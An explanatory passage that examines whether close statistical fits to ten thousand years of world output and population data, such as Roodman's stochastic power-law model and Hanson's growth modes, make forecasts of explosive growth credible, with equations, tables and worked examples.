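# Does a better statistical fit to economic history make a forecast of future growth credible?

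## The question, the growth record and the curves fitted to it

A long-run growth forecast estimates how large an economy will be many decades from now. Forecasters usually fit a curve to a record of past output and extend the curve. For the world economy, the results vary widely with the choice of record and curve, and some curves that fit history very well imply growth without limit before the middle of this century. Economists and AI researchers therefore disagree about how strongly a close fit to the past supports a forecast.

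### Two trends and where they lead

Growth at the frontier, meaning in the most productive countries, has been steady. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes US growth as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, output per person rises almost twentyfold over the period. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on Jones's work, includes a chart in which even the Great Depression and the rebound after it look like interruptions to a 2% line. But Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that the trend is less striking in England and Western Europe.

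By contrast, the growth rate of gross world product (GWP) has risen over ten thousand years. GWP is the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for inflation. By Davidson's dating, its growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise thus took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

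If the frontier trend continues, people in the richest countries would be about four times as well off in 2100 as they are today. World growth would be slightly higher, since poorer countries are still catching up and population is still rising. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts the conventional expectation at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, GWP would rise from about $74 trillion in 2019 to roughly $540 trillion in 2100, in 1990 dollars. If the acceleration continues instead, GWP growth would within a few decades exceed 30% a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. One such curve in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, reaches $500 trillion in 2037.

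Part of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. GWP growth combines frontier growth, catch-up growth and population growth, and for most of history nearly all of it was population growth. In Roodman's figures, population rose about 110-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while output per person rose by a little over half, from $400 to $625 a year. But the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the conflict, because output per person has also accelerated over the longer run, a pattern Davidson finds in the US, English and French series.

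Growth rates this small are easier to picture as doubling times. At a constant rate, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage, so 2% a year means 35 years and 0.03% means about 2,300. The following averages are for nine periods of Roodman's GWP series.

| Period | GWP at end of period (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
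| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 741 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–2000 | 36,806 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 2000–2019 | 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 years |

Growth has clearly accelerated, but unevenly. It slowed in the first millennium CE and has not risen since the second half of the twentieth century. The early figures are rough reconstructions. The one for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, and for many later dates before 1500 Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income per person moved in step with population. His error margins, taken from a database that climate modellers use, fall from 100% for 10,000 BCE to 75% for 1 CE, 25%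 for 1700 and 1% for 2000.

### A growth rate that depends on size

Most of the accelerating curves come from a single equation. Let y stand for output and g for its growth rate, that is, the yearly increase in y divided by y. Then

g = s·y^B

Here s is a fixed number that sets the general pace. B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy.

If B is 0, then y^B equals 1 at every size, and g equals s for ever. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, and growth is superexponential. To see how much faster, suppose output rises by 1%. Then y^B rises by about B%, and so does g. Since output is rising at the rate g, the growth rate must itself be rising at the rate B·g, which means that its yearly increase is

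dg/dt = B·g²

The consequence is easiest to see by following 1/g instead of g. By the ordinary rules of calculus, 1/g changes at the rate −(1/g²)·dg/dt, which comes to −B. So 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/g reaches zero, g is infinite. Starting from a growth rate g0, this happens after

1/(B·g0) years

Mathematicians call the date a finite-time singularity. The same reasoning gives the time that growth needs to climb from any rate g0 to any higher rate g1, because 1/g has to fall from 1/g0 to 1/g1 at B per year:

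T = (1/B)·(1/g0 − 1/g1)

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55. At that value, growth doubles whenever y^0.55 doubles, which requires output to multiply by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. A tenfold rise in growth requires output to multiply by about 66. According to the time formula, growth takes about 5,450 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, 545 years to reach 3%, and another 55 years to reach 30%. The two longer intervals are fairly close to Davidson's gaps of roughly 6,400 and 500 years, which helps explain why such a simple equation can match such a long record. Counted from shortly after 1900, the 55-year interval would have brought 30% growth by about 1960, but actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019.

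Under the formula, the date of a singularity is also sensitive to the starting growth rate. Starting from 3% growth, with B = 0.55, output would become infinite after 61 years. Roodman's median date of 2047 is only 28 years after 2019 because his estimates of s and B imply growth of about 7% at the 2019 level of output, roughly twice the actual rate.

Infinitely many doublings can fit into 61 years if each takes about a third less time than the one before. The doublings take 19 years, then 13, 9, 6 and so on, and these times add up to a finite total. Not all accelerating growth has this property. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its logarithm, so that each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. Its doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum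 of that series has no limit. Such a quantity eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity, so evidence that growth accelerates is not by itself evidence for a singularity.

Ord is unsure whether any researcher in the field believes the singularity in the equation will actually happen. Researchers usually think the equation stops matching reality some time before the singularity date, but may still be the best description of a long period leading up to it. Similarly, an exponential curve can describe the early spread of an animal population that later runs out of food.

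The word "hyperbolic" can mislead newcomers to this literature. Many writers use it for any B above 0, but some reserve it for B = 1, where growth is directly proportional to output. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman objects that readers can easily mistake evidence against B = 1 for evidence against acceleration in general, although any positive B leads to a singularity.

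The other habit concerns charts. For B above 0 the equation has the solution

y = (s·B·(tc − t))^(−1/B)

where tc is the date of the singularity. If a chart plots the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the years remaining until tc, this solution becomes a straight line. On such a chart the GWP record hugs the line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to ripples. But somebody has to pick the end date before drawing the chart. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, also plots growth rates directly against the level of output, which makes the data look noisier and needs no arbitrary date.

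### What it means to fit a curve

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, here s and B, so that the curve is as close as possible to the data. No curve with only a few parameters passes through every point, so an error term represents the gaps.

Roodman's comment on Garfinkel's essay explains why the error term matters so much. If the errors may take any form, every curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Statisticians therefore commit in advance to how the errors should behave. The standard assumption is that they average zero and that one error does not help predict the next. Suppose a curve has population levelling off in 1950 while real population keeps climbing. Every error after 1950 then has the same sign, which strongly suggests that the curve has the wrong shape, even if it looks close to the data.

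Once a model specifies how its errors behave, statisticians can calculate its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the model were true. For example, a fair coin has about a 12% chance of giving seven heads in ten tosses, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has about a 27% chance. If we observe seven heads, the biased coin therefore has the higher likelihood. Roodman uses maximum likelihood, a method that searches for the parameters that make the observed history most probable. Statisticians can also compare rival models by their likelihoods, although a model with more parameters has more freedom to fit the data.

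All this measures in-sample fit, which is how closely a model matches the data used to estimate it. Out-of-sample accuracy is how closely it predicts data not used to estimate it. The two can differ within a single study. When Roodman fitted his model to the whole record since 10,000 BCE, most observations fell near the middle of the range the model gave for them. When he refitted it at each date using only earlier data, GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range, GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and the values since 1990 were low in the range.

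A model that accurately predicts past data it was not fitted to can still fail after a regime change, which is a change in the process that generates the data. Relations estimated before the change no longer hold after it. A likely example is the fall in birth rates in rich countries from about 1880, when higher output stopped leading to more people.

Of the possible regime changes, an intelligence explosion has drawn the most attention to these curves. It is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Ord notes that recent models of the process often use the same power-law equation as the growth literature, with AI capability in place of output.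 A singularity in such a model therefore describes AI capability, and connecting it to GWP requires further assumptions.

### Three questions and four positions

Arguments about growth curves often confuse whether a curve describes the past with whether the process behind it will continue. The first question depends on the quality of old data and the behaviour of the errors. The second is about causes, and past data alone can't settle it, because the record up to today could look the same whether or not the growth regime is about to change. Roodman accepts this about his own results: "The best model for the past may not be the best for the future."

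Someone could accept that growth has accelerated, and expect it to do so again, without trusting the predicted date. With growth at 3%, raising the scale exponent from 0.55 to 1 moves the singularity from 61 years away to 33. And if acceleration can't resume until a new technology arrives, the date depends mainly on that technology, and the old curve may hold no information about it.

Writers on long-run growth have taken four main positions. Roodman, building on Michael Kremer's work, treats ten thousand years of acceleration as broadly one process and argues that any forecast should give weight to its continuing. Hanson and Garfinkel see history as a series of separate growth regimes, though Hanson thinks a much faster one could follow and Garfinkel finds less reason to expect another surge. Forecasters who follow what Davidson calls the standard story expect growth to stay close to the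 steady rate of the last 150 years until the end of the century. Davidson himself holds that a fitted curve is a good guide only while its causes last, so the case for explosive growth depends on whether AI can restore the feedback that falling birth rates broke.

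## The case for extending ten thousand years of accelerating growth

People who treat the long acceleration as a guide to the future argue that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says it is over for good. Growth has risen along with the size of the economy, one equation with a few parameters follows most of that rise, and the recent period of steadier growth is short by comparison. Growth has slowed before, and Roodman notes that each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. A forecaster who predicts no further acceleration therefore needs one rule for the past and another for the future. Roodman grants that different eras may follow different patterns, but he invokes Occam's razor against assuming a complete break without need.

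Roodman describes his method as an outside view, a forecast from the statistics of past cases that leaves aside the particulars of the present one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that experts predict better when they add such statistics to their own reading of a case, the inside view. For world growth, the inside view is the conventional forecast of 2.5% a year or less, which assumes that population will level off and that catch-up growth in poor countries will run out. The outside view is based only on how the growth rate has changed in the past as output rose. Roodman doesn't want it to replace the inside view, and expects most of the benefit to come from the disagreement between the two.

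The method has less data here than usual. A forecast of how far a bridge will run over budget can draw on hundreds of finished bridges, but there is only one world economy, and Roodman's preferred sample has 36 observations of it.

### More people, more ideas

The case for extending the curve needs a causal explanation, because there would be little reason to extend a curve that matched history only by coincidence. The usual explanation starts from the fact that an idea such as the plough takes the same effort to invent whether one farmer uses it or a million do. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with two older arguments. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that more people means more potential inventors. Thomas Malthus had argued that better technology lets the land feed more people, whose numbers then grow until living standards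 fall back to where they started.

Let P be population and A the level of technology. Output is A·P^a, with a below 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per person is then A·P^(a−1). If births and deaths always return income to the same subsistence level, population has to grow 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. With a at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are, so technology grows at the rate r·P, where r is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

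growth rate of P = (r/(1−a))·P

This is the power-law equation with a scale exponent B of exactly 1, applied to population instead of output.

Ideas cross borders, so the model doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. The model also allows invention to get harder. If each new idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B drops from 1 to about two-thirds, but growth still accelerates.

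An economy can reinvest its output in more than population growth. Roodman gives an example with four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology), each starting at 1 unit and together producing 1 unit of output. Over a generation, reinvesting that output raises every input to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting those 4 units raises each input to 6, three times its previous level, so output rises ninefold to 36. Another round would raise output to 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation (1, 2, 4, 8), which is ordinary exponential growth.

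Standard growth theory avoids runaway growth by assumption. In the model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, the economy settles into steady growth because technology and the labour force grow at constant rates, which the model doesn't explain. When Roodman lets output feed back into the growth of every input, steady growth essentially never occurs, and the economy either takes off or decays.

On this view, the steady growth of the last 150 years is the puzzle. Roodman thinks the most sensible explanation so far is Jones's, in which constant growth ultimately comes from population growth. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at much the same pace. He concludes that the steady period could be a century-scale pause in the acceleration. That is a reasonable possibility, but the lack of a tidy theory for a trend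 is weak evidence that the trend will end.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer tested the mechanism on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990, which gave him 37 periods of growth. He fitted a straight line to the growth rate in each period against population at the start of that period. The line would slope upwards from the origin if the model was right, but would be flat and above zero if technology advanced at a pace unrelated to population.

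Each additional billion people went with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error (the typical margin of error in an estimate) of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. Dropping the data from before 200 BCE hardly changed the slope, and three other reconstructions of world population gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

Kremer then estimated the exponent, B, instead of fixing it at 1. He got 0.91, 1.03, 1.22 and 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he left out the last two, when birth rates were already falling. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt", since quite different values fitted almost equally well.

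Two series that both rise over time can look related when they aren't, so Kremer checked that the data did not drift away from his fitted line without returning, as they might if the two trends were unconnected. Random mistakes in the population figures also weaken the link he found between larger populations and faster growth. If a historian puts the population of some year too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, which pairs a low population with high growth.

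In Kremer's regressions on the full sample, errors in neighbouring periods were still correlated, which he thought might reflect a break around 200 BCE. The calendar year was a poor substitute for population, but he acknowledged that some exponential functions of the year could replace population in the regression. The fit alone therefore can't show whether growth sped up because populations were larger or for some other reason.

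Comparing populations that developed separately is one way to test whether population drives invention. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and left five regions with almost no contact. If population drives invention, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have been ahead in technology when Europeans re-established contact around 1500.

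| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

The regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. The Tasmanians lacked both, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that chance alone would put the four regions still inhabited in this order one time in 24, and all five regions one time in 120.

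This is better evidence of causation than the regression, because it compares separate histories instead of following one. But the odds hold only if every order was equally likely when population had no effect. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and that alone could produce the same ranking. The magnitudes fit less well than the order. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his regression. The model then predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure. He suggests that differences in land quality and errors in the starting population explain part of the gap.

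Kremer never proposed extending the curve to infinity. In the fuller version of his model, rising incomes eventually reduce birth rates and population growth slows.

### Building chance into the curve

Roodman kept Kremer's mechanism but found a fault in the statistics. Kremer gave each period its own independent error, as if a plague or a lucky invention affected growth in that period and had no effect afterward. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, the effect must persist, because a good century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster.

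For example, without shocks, an economy of size 100 with B equal to 1 and first-period growth of 50% (far too high, but it makes the effect visible) reaches 150, then 263, then 607. If a shock adds 25 percentage points to growth in the first period only, the economy ends at 866, which is 259 higher. If the shock subtracts 25 points instead, it ends at 409, which is 198 lower. Under exponential growth at a constant 50%, the same shocks would change the final size by 56 in either direction.

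Over long gaps the possible outcomes therefore spread out and develop a long upper tail, which Kremer's error term misses. Roodman's solution was to let shocks arrive continuously and feed into everything after them. He wrote the paper in 2020, so his data stop in 2019, and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. Divided through by output y, his equation is

dy/y = (s·y^B + δ)·dt + σ·y^(B/2)·dW

The left side is growth over a tiny interval of time dt. In the familiar term s·y^B, growth depends on size. δ is the constant rate at which productive capacity wears away or increases, whatever the size of the economy. In the last term, dW is a random step, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets how large the shocks are. The steps over any number of years add up to a draw from a bell curve whose variance equals that number, so the model treats a decade and a millennium consistently.

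Roodman chose the exponent B/2 in the random term because it makes the equation solvable. He warns that this choice may lead him to misjudge how random history has been.

The solution comes from tracking X = y^(−B) instead of output, y. Without shocks, X is proportional to 1/g, where g is the growth rate, and falls steadily to zero. Shocks make its path irregular, but output still becomes infinite when X reaches zero. Financial economists use the same kind of process to model interest rates, so the formulas for its probabilities already existed. Under Roodman's preferred estimates, with output in billions of dollars, X was about 0.00206 in 2019 and drifts down by about 0.000072 a year. At that rate, it would reach zero in about 28.5 years, which gives the date of 2047.

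To estimate the parameters s, B, δ and σ, he starts with trial values. The formulas then give the probability of each observation, given the previous one and the number of years between them. He multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole record, then finds the parameter values that maximise it. The observations don't need to be evenly spaced, which helps because the first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. The oldest figures count about a third as much as modern ones.

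Roodman checked the method on simulated histories in which B was 0.552. His estimates scattered around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. Since he generated those histories from his own equation, the check shows that the method is precise if the equation is right.

### What the estimates show

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. It uses data from 10,000 BCE onward, with one observation per decade after 1950. B would be zero if growth were exponential, but the estimate is eleven standard errors above zero. A direct comparison of likelihoods also decisively rejects exponential growth. In the fitted model, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69.

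We can learn very little about the world from that last number, because it is calculated on the assumption that the equation is correct and will stay correct. Under the equation, the only alternative to explosion is for output to dwindle away permanently, which would take an extremely unlikely run of bad luck in a $74 trillion economy. The calculation leaves out the uncertainty that matters, which is whether the equation still applies.

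Between 10,000 BCE and 2019, actual GWP mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. This close match is not very surprising, because Roodman chose the parameters to fit the actual path and the simulations vary enormously. In one set of twenty, one history explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE.

A stricter test compares each observation with the model's prediction from the one before. If the model is right, each observation should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predicted distribution, and that percentile should not help predict the next observation's percentile. Roodman ran both checks on four versions of the data. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a departure at least as large as the one observed if the model were true, and statisticians usually count a value below 0.05 as a failure.

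| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion date | Evenly spread? (p) | Independent? (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 0.49 | 0.007 |

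All four versions fail the test of independence, and the two that use annual data also fail the other test. The decade-by-decade versions pass it, but Roodman suspects that this may be only because fewer observations make failures harder to detect. As in Roodman's refits on earlier data, output is high in its predicted range during the industrial revolution, and each observation since 1960 is lower in its range than the one before. The model can produce an industrial revolution that sudden, or a slowdown that persistent, only through a series of coincidences.

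The median date ranges from 2041 to 2073 across the four versions. Roodman prefers the version that gives 2047, though he describes his preference as mild. His reasons are that annual figures include recessions and recoveries, in which a high year tends to precede a weak one, which may bias B downwards, and that data from before 10,000 BCE reach back past the origin of language, after which ideas could spread much faster. Raising or lowering the ancient figures by their error margins moves the date less, to between 2043 and 2050. Ending the series in 2000 brings the date forward to 2031.

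The million-year version with annual data gives a 98% chance that growth never takes off from the tiny human economy of one million BCE. Either humanity was extraordinarily lucky, and only people in a lucky world would be around to model their growth, or the model leaves out something important. Roodman allows for both and says that the model is surely incomplete.

Roodman also fitted the equation to other series. For population alone, B is almost the same, at 0.56, but the median explosion year moves to 2175 (standard error 48 years), presumably because fertility has fallen worldwide. The equation does worse with income per person, which stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then shot up. An exponent high enough to match the recent rise (1.7 for the world) makes growth take off far too early, and in the median simulation income per person becomes infinite before 6600 BCE. The same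 happens with income in France, which he uses to represent the frontier because its records go back so far.

He expected the model to fit income per person poorly, because the equation describes something that reinvests in itself, and income per person doesn't do that. The poor fit still matters for the forecast. Most past GWP growth was population growth, so the long record mainly shows how a larger population came to grow faster. If population grows slowly, a future explosion would have to come almost entirely from output per person, the series the model fits worst.

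### An impossible date and an unstable system

Roodman doesn't believe that output will be infinite in 2047, or ever. He follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity in a model as a sign that the model no longer applies, because some factor that was safe to leave out has begun to matter. Newton's laws fail near the speed of light in much the same way.

He suggests three factors the model may be missing. New technology takes time to spread, but in the equation every improvement feeds back instantly. The delay may not matter when growth is 1% a year, but it would at 1% an hour. Accounting for it rules out an infinite economy but still allows a gigantic one. The model also keeps the shares of output that people consume and invest fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour as growth took off. And it leaves out the limits on energy and natural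 resources.

Roodman added resources to a simulated economy with several inputs. The resources renewed slowly, and production used them up. Output took off as before, but then the resources collapsed, which brought output down to zero. Roodman chose the numbers for illustration and hopes the result is unrealistic. Still, the simulation shows that an economy can, in principle, accelerate for thousands of years without heading for infinite output. The simplest model's impossible prediction is therefore no reason to dismiss every model of accelerating growth.

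He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. A system whose growth depends on its size tends to move away from any steady path. If the old pattern resumes, he considers AI the most likely cause of another explosion in growth, but he takes environmental collapse and an AI disaster just as seriously.

The model can matter even to a forecaster who mostly disbelieves it. Suppose a forecaster gives it a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise expects steady growth. Steady growth is still the most likely outcome, but the chance of an economic explosion by the early 2060s is now close to 10%. That estimate depends on the one-in-ten chance given to the model, which the fit to past data doesn't determine.

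### "Maybe, maybe not"

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defends a much weaker claim about the curve in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel's essay arguing against a long hyperbolic trend. Part of his case concerns simplicity. A model with three separate exponential eras has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is false. Each particular setting of those numbers also deserves less belief in advance, because so many other settings are possible. Christiano therefore starts out favouring continuous but noisy acceleration. He readily concedes that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too unreliable to show much either way.

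Still, he thinks the historical record supports only a modest forecast of "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will take off soon. He pictures accelerations as arriving somewhat at random, on a timescale that depends on how fast the economy is growing, so each doubling of output brings a significant chance of another acceleration. Several decades of slowing growth also lead him to raise the odds of stagnation.

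Christiano doesn't give a number for the chance of a marked acceleration in growth each time world output doubles, and the forecast depends heavily on it. At recent growth rates, output would double about four times by 2100. If the chance is 10% per doubling, the chance of at least one marked acceleration by then is about one in three. At 25% per doubling, it is about two in three. A marked acceleration could still fall well short of explosive growth, which would take roughly a tenfold increase in the growth rate.

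In an earlier, bolder-sounding post, *Hyperbolic growth*, he bets that acceleration will eventually continue, and sketches a future in which output takes 20 years to double, then 10, 5, 2 and 1. He admits he has little idea whether the sequence will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, and he later described this scenario as his single most likely guess, though he thought no specific version was very probable.

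Even a "maybe" with no date attached is a large change for the many people who assume, without much thought, that the future will resemble the recent past. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* supports it from the same record by noting that growth today is many times faster than before the industrial revolution, so large changes in the growth rate have clearly been possible. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* goes further. It concedes that better data could overturn Roodman's extrapolation, but offers the guess that a good replacement would still show a substantial chance of explosive growth this century.

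Christiano's claim doesn't depend on the acceleration having been smooth. If growth rose in a few great jumps, as Garfinkel thinks it may have, another jump is possible. Christiano judges the timing from current developments in technology.

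## The case that history is a series of separate growth regimes

On the regime view, foraging, farming and industrial economies each grew by a different process. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel suggests that human evolution may have been the main source of growth among foragers. Farmers multiplied by converting land, spreading better crops and animals, and building up capital that wandering groups could not keep. Industrial societies have grown through organised research and fossil fuels. Growth was faster in each regime than in the one before, so a curve with a rising growth rate fits the whole record fairly well. But if this view is right, the curve does not describe a single mechanism, and it gives no reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising within the present regime.

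### Acceleration from steady parts

An economy's growth rate can rise even if each sector grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector produces 100 units and grows at 1% a year, while a new sector produces 1 unit and grows at 10%. Total growth starts at about 1.1%. After 54 years the new sector reaches the size of the old one and total growth is 5.5%. Growth then levels off towards 10%.

Hanson applied this idea to all of human history. He took an output series that DeLong (1998) had built from population estimates, replaced its oldest figures and extended it back to two million BCE. A sum of four exponentials fitted the 54 observations with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

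One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to no familiar era. It seemed to be there only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three modes and an adjustable speed of transition. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A large value of a makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, while a value close to 0 stretches the transition out. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He takes the first to mean that farming displaced foraging because the two competed for land and labour, and the second to mean that farming and industry helped each other. This version had an average error of 1.7%.

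| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest from | Doubling time, three-mode version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the three-mode version, industry does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020. The industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, which is growth of almost 12% a year. World output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he attributes the difference to the economy being in the middle of a long transition.

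The gap between 1.8% and 10% makes the case against a single curve look stronger than it is. A sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate for each term), while a hyperbola has three at most. Hanson's hyperbola was also smooth, so a plague or a good century counted as an error for as long as its effects lasted. In Roodman's later equation, such shocks affect later growth. Roodman also points out, in his comment on Garfinkel's essay, that Hanson never specified how the errors should behave. The largest errors in Hanson's fit were swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring errors were not independent.

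### From three modes to a fourth

Hanson then asked what another transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging economies, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. For a third case he used the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years before humans appeared. Foraging economies grew about 150 times as fast as those brains. Dividing 6.3 years by these three ratios gives new doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

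The four-term sum gives a much wider range. Its industrial mode doubles every 15 years and its past speed-ups vary more, so the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. The two versions fit the past almost equally well, so we can't use the fit to decide whether to expect an economy that doubles in two weeks or in four years. The forecast also changed between drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing the first draft, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In the abstract of the final version, dated December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

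Hanson estimated when the industrial mode would end by assuming that it would last for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes. In the four-term sum, the three most recent modes gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066. In the version he preferred, foraging and farming gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote. Counting the doublings differently moved those two dates to 2067 and 2075.

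Hanson also refitted both versions to data ending in 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would rise 35-fold over the following century, close to the 37-fold rise in the data. The three-mode version predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the industrial transition in about 2060. The version with the slightly better fit to the whole record therefore made the worse forecast. Part of the 37-fold rise comes from DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods, which multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. Roodman leaves this adjustment out of his series because the quality and variety of goods improved before 1800 too.

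Hanson's simplest explanation for the long wait between modes is that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy is large, dense or advanced enough. In a variant, a larger economy has more chances to discover a faster mode. This variant is hard to distinguish from a single process in which size drives growth, except that the growth rate rises in jumps.

Roodman notes that a sequence of jumps can even lead to a singularity. Suppose each future mode lasts nine doublings, the next mode doubles output every two weeks, and each later mode is 150 times as fast as the one before. The next mode would last about four months, and all the modes after it would fit into a single day. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series, and expected the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

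*A note on historical economic growth* treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, but says there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed. Two transitions in human history, plus a third taken from animal brains, are too few to establish a pattern. Garfinkel draws a more cautious conclusion from the same history. The growth rate has jumped twice, and he thinks a forecaster reasoning from that alone should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. He gives no date for it, so his estimate is compatible with another century of steady growth.

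### Growth before 1700

Garfinkel's essay mainly compares two explanations of past growth. If larger populations caused faster growth, the growth rate should have tended to rise throughout the farming era. But if the industrial revolution was a phase transition, a fairly brief change from a slow-growing economy to a fast-growing one, the growth rate need not have risen beforehand. Both explanations include the jump after 1700, so only earlier data can distinguish them. A positive scale exponent for the whole record can't, because, as Garfinkel points out, a population with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce one.

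Garfinkel therefore fitted the power-law equation to world population up to 1700 only. The confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, the value for exponential growth. When he added later observations one at a time, the exponent did not become clearly positive until about 1750. When he gave more weight to longer periods, it became positive much earlier, but mostly because of a single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

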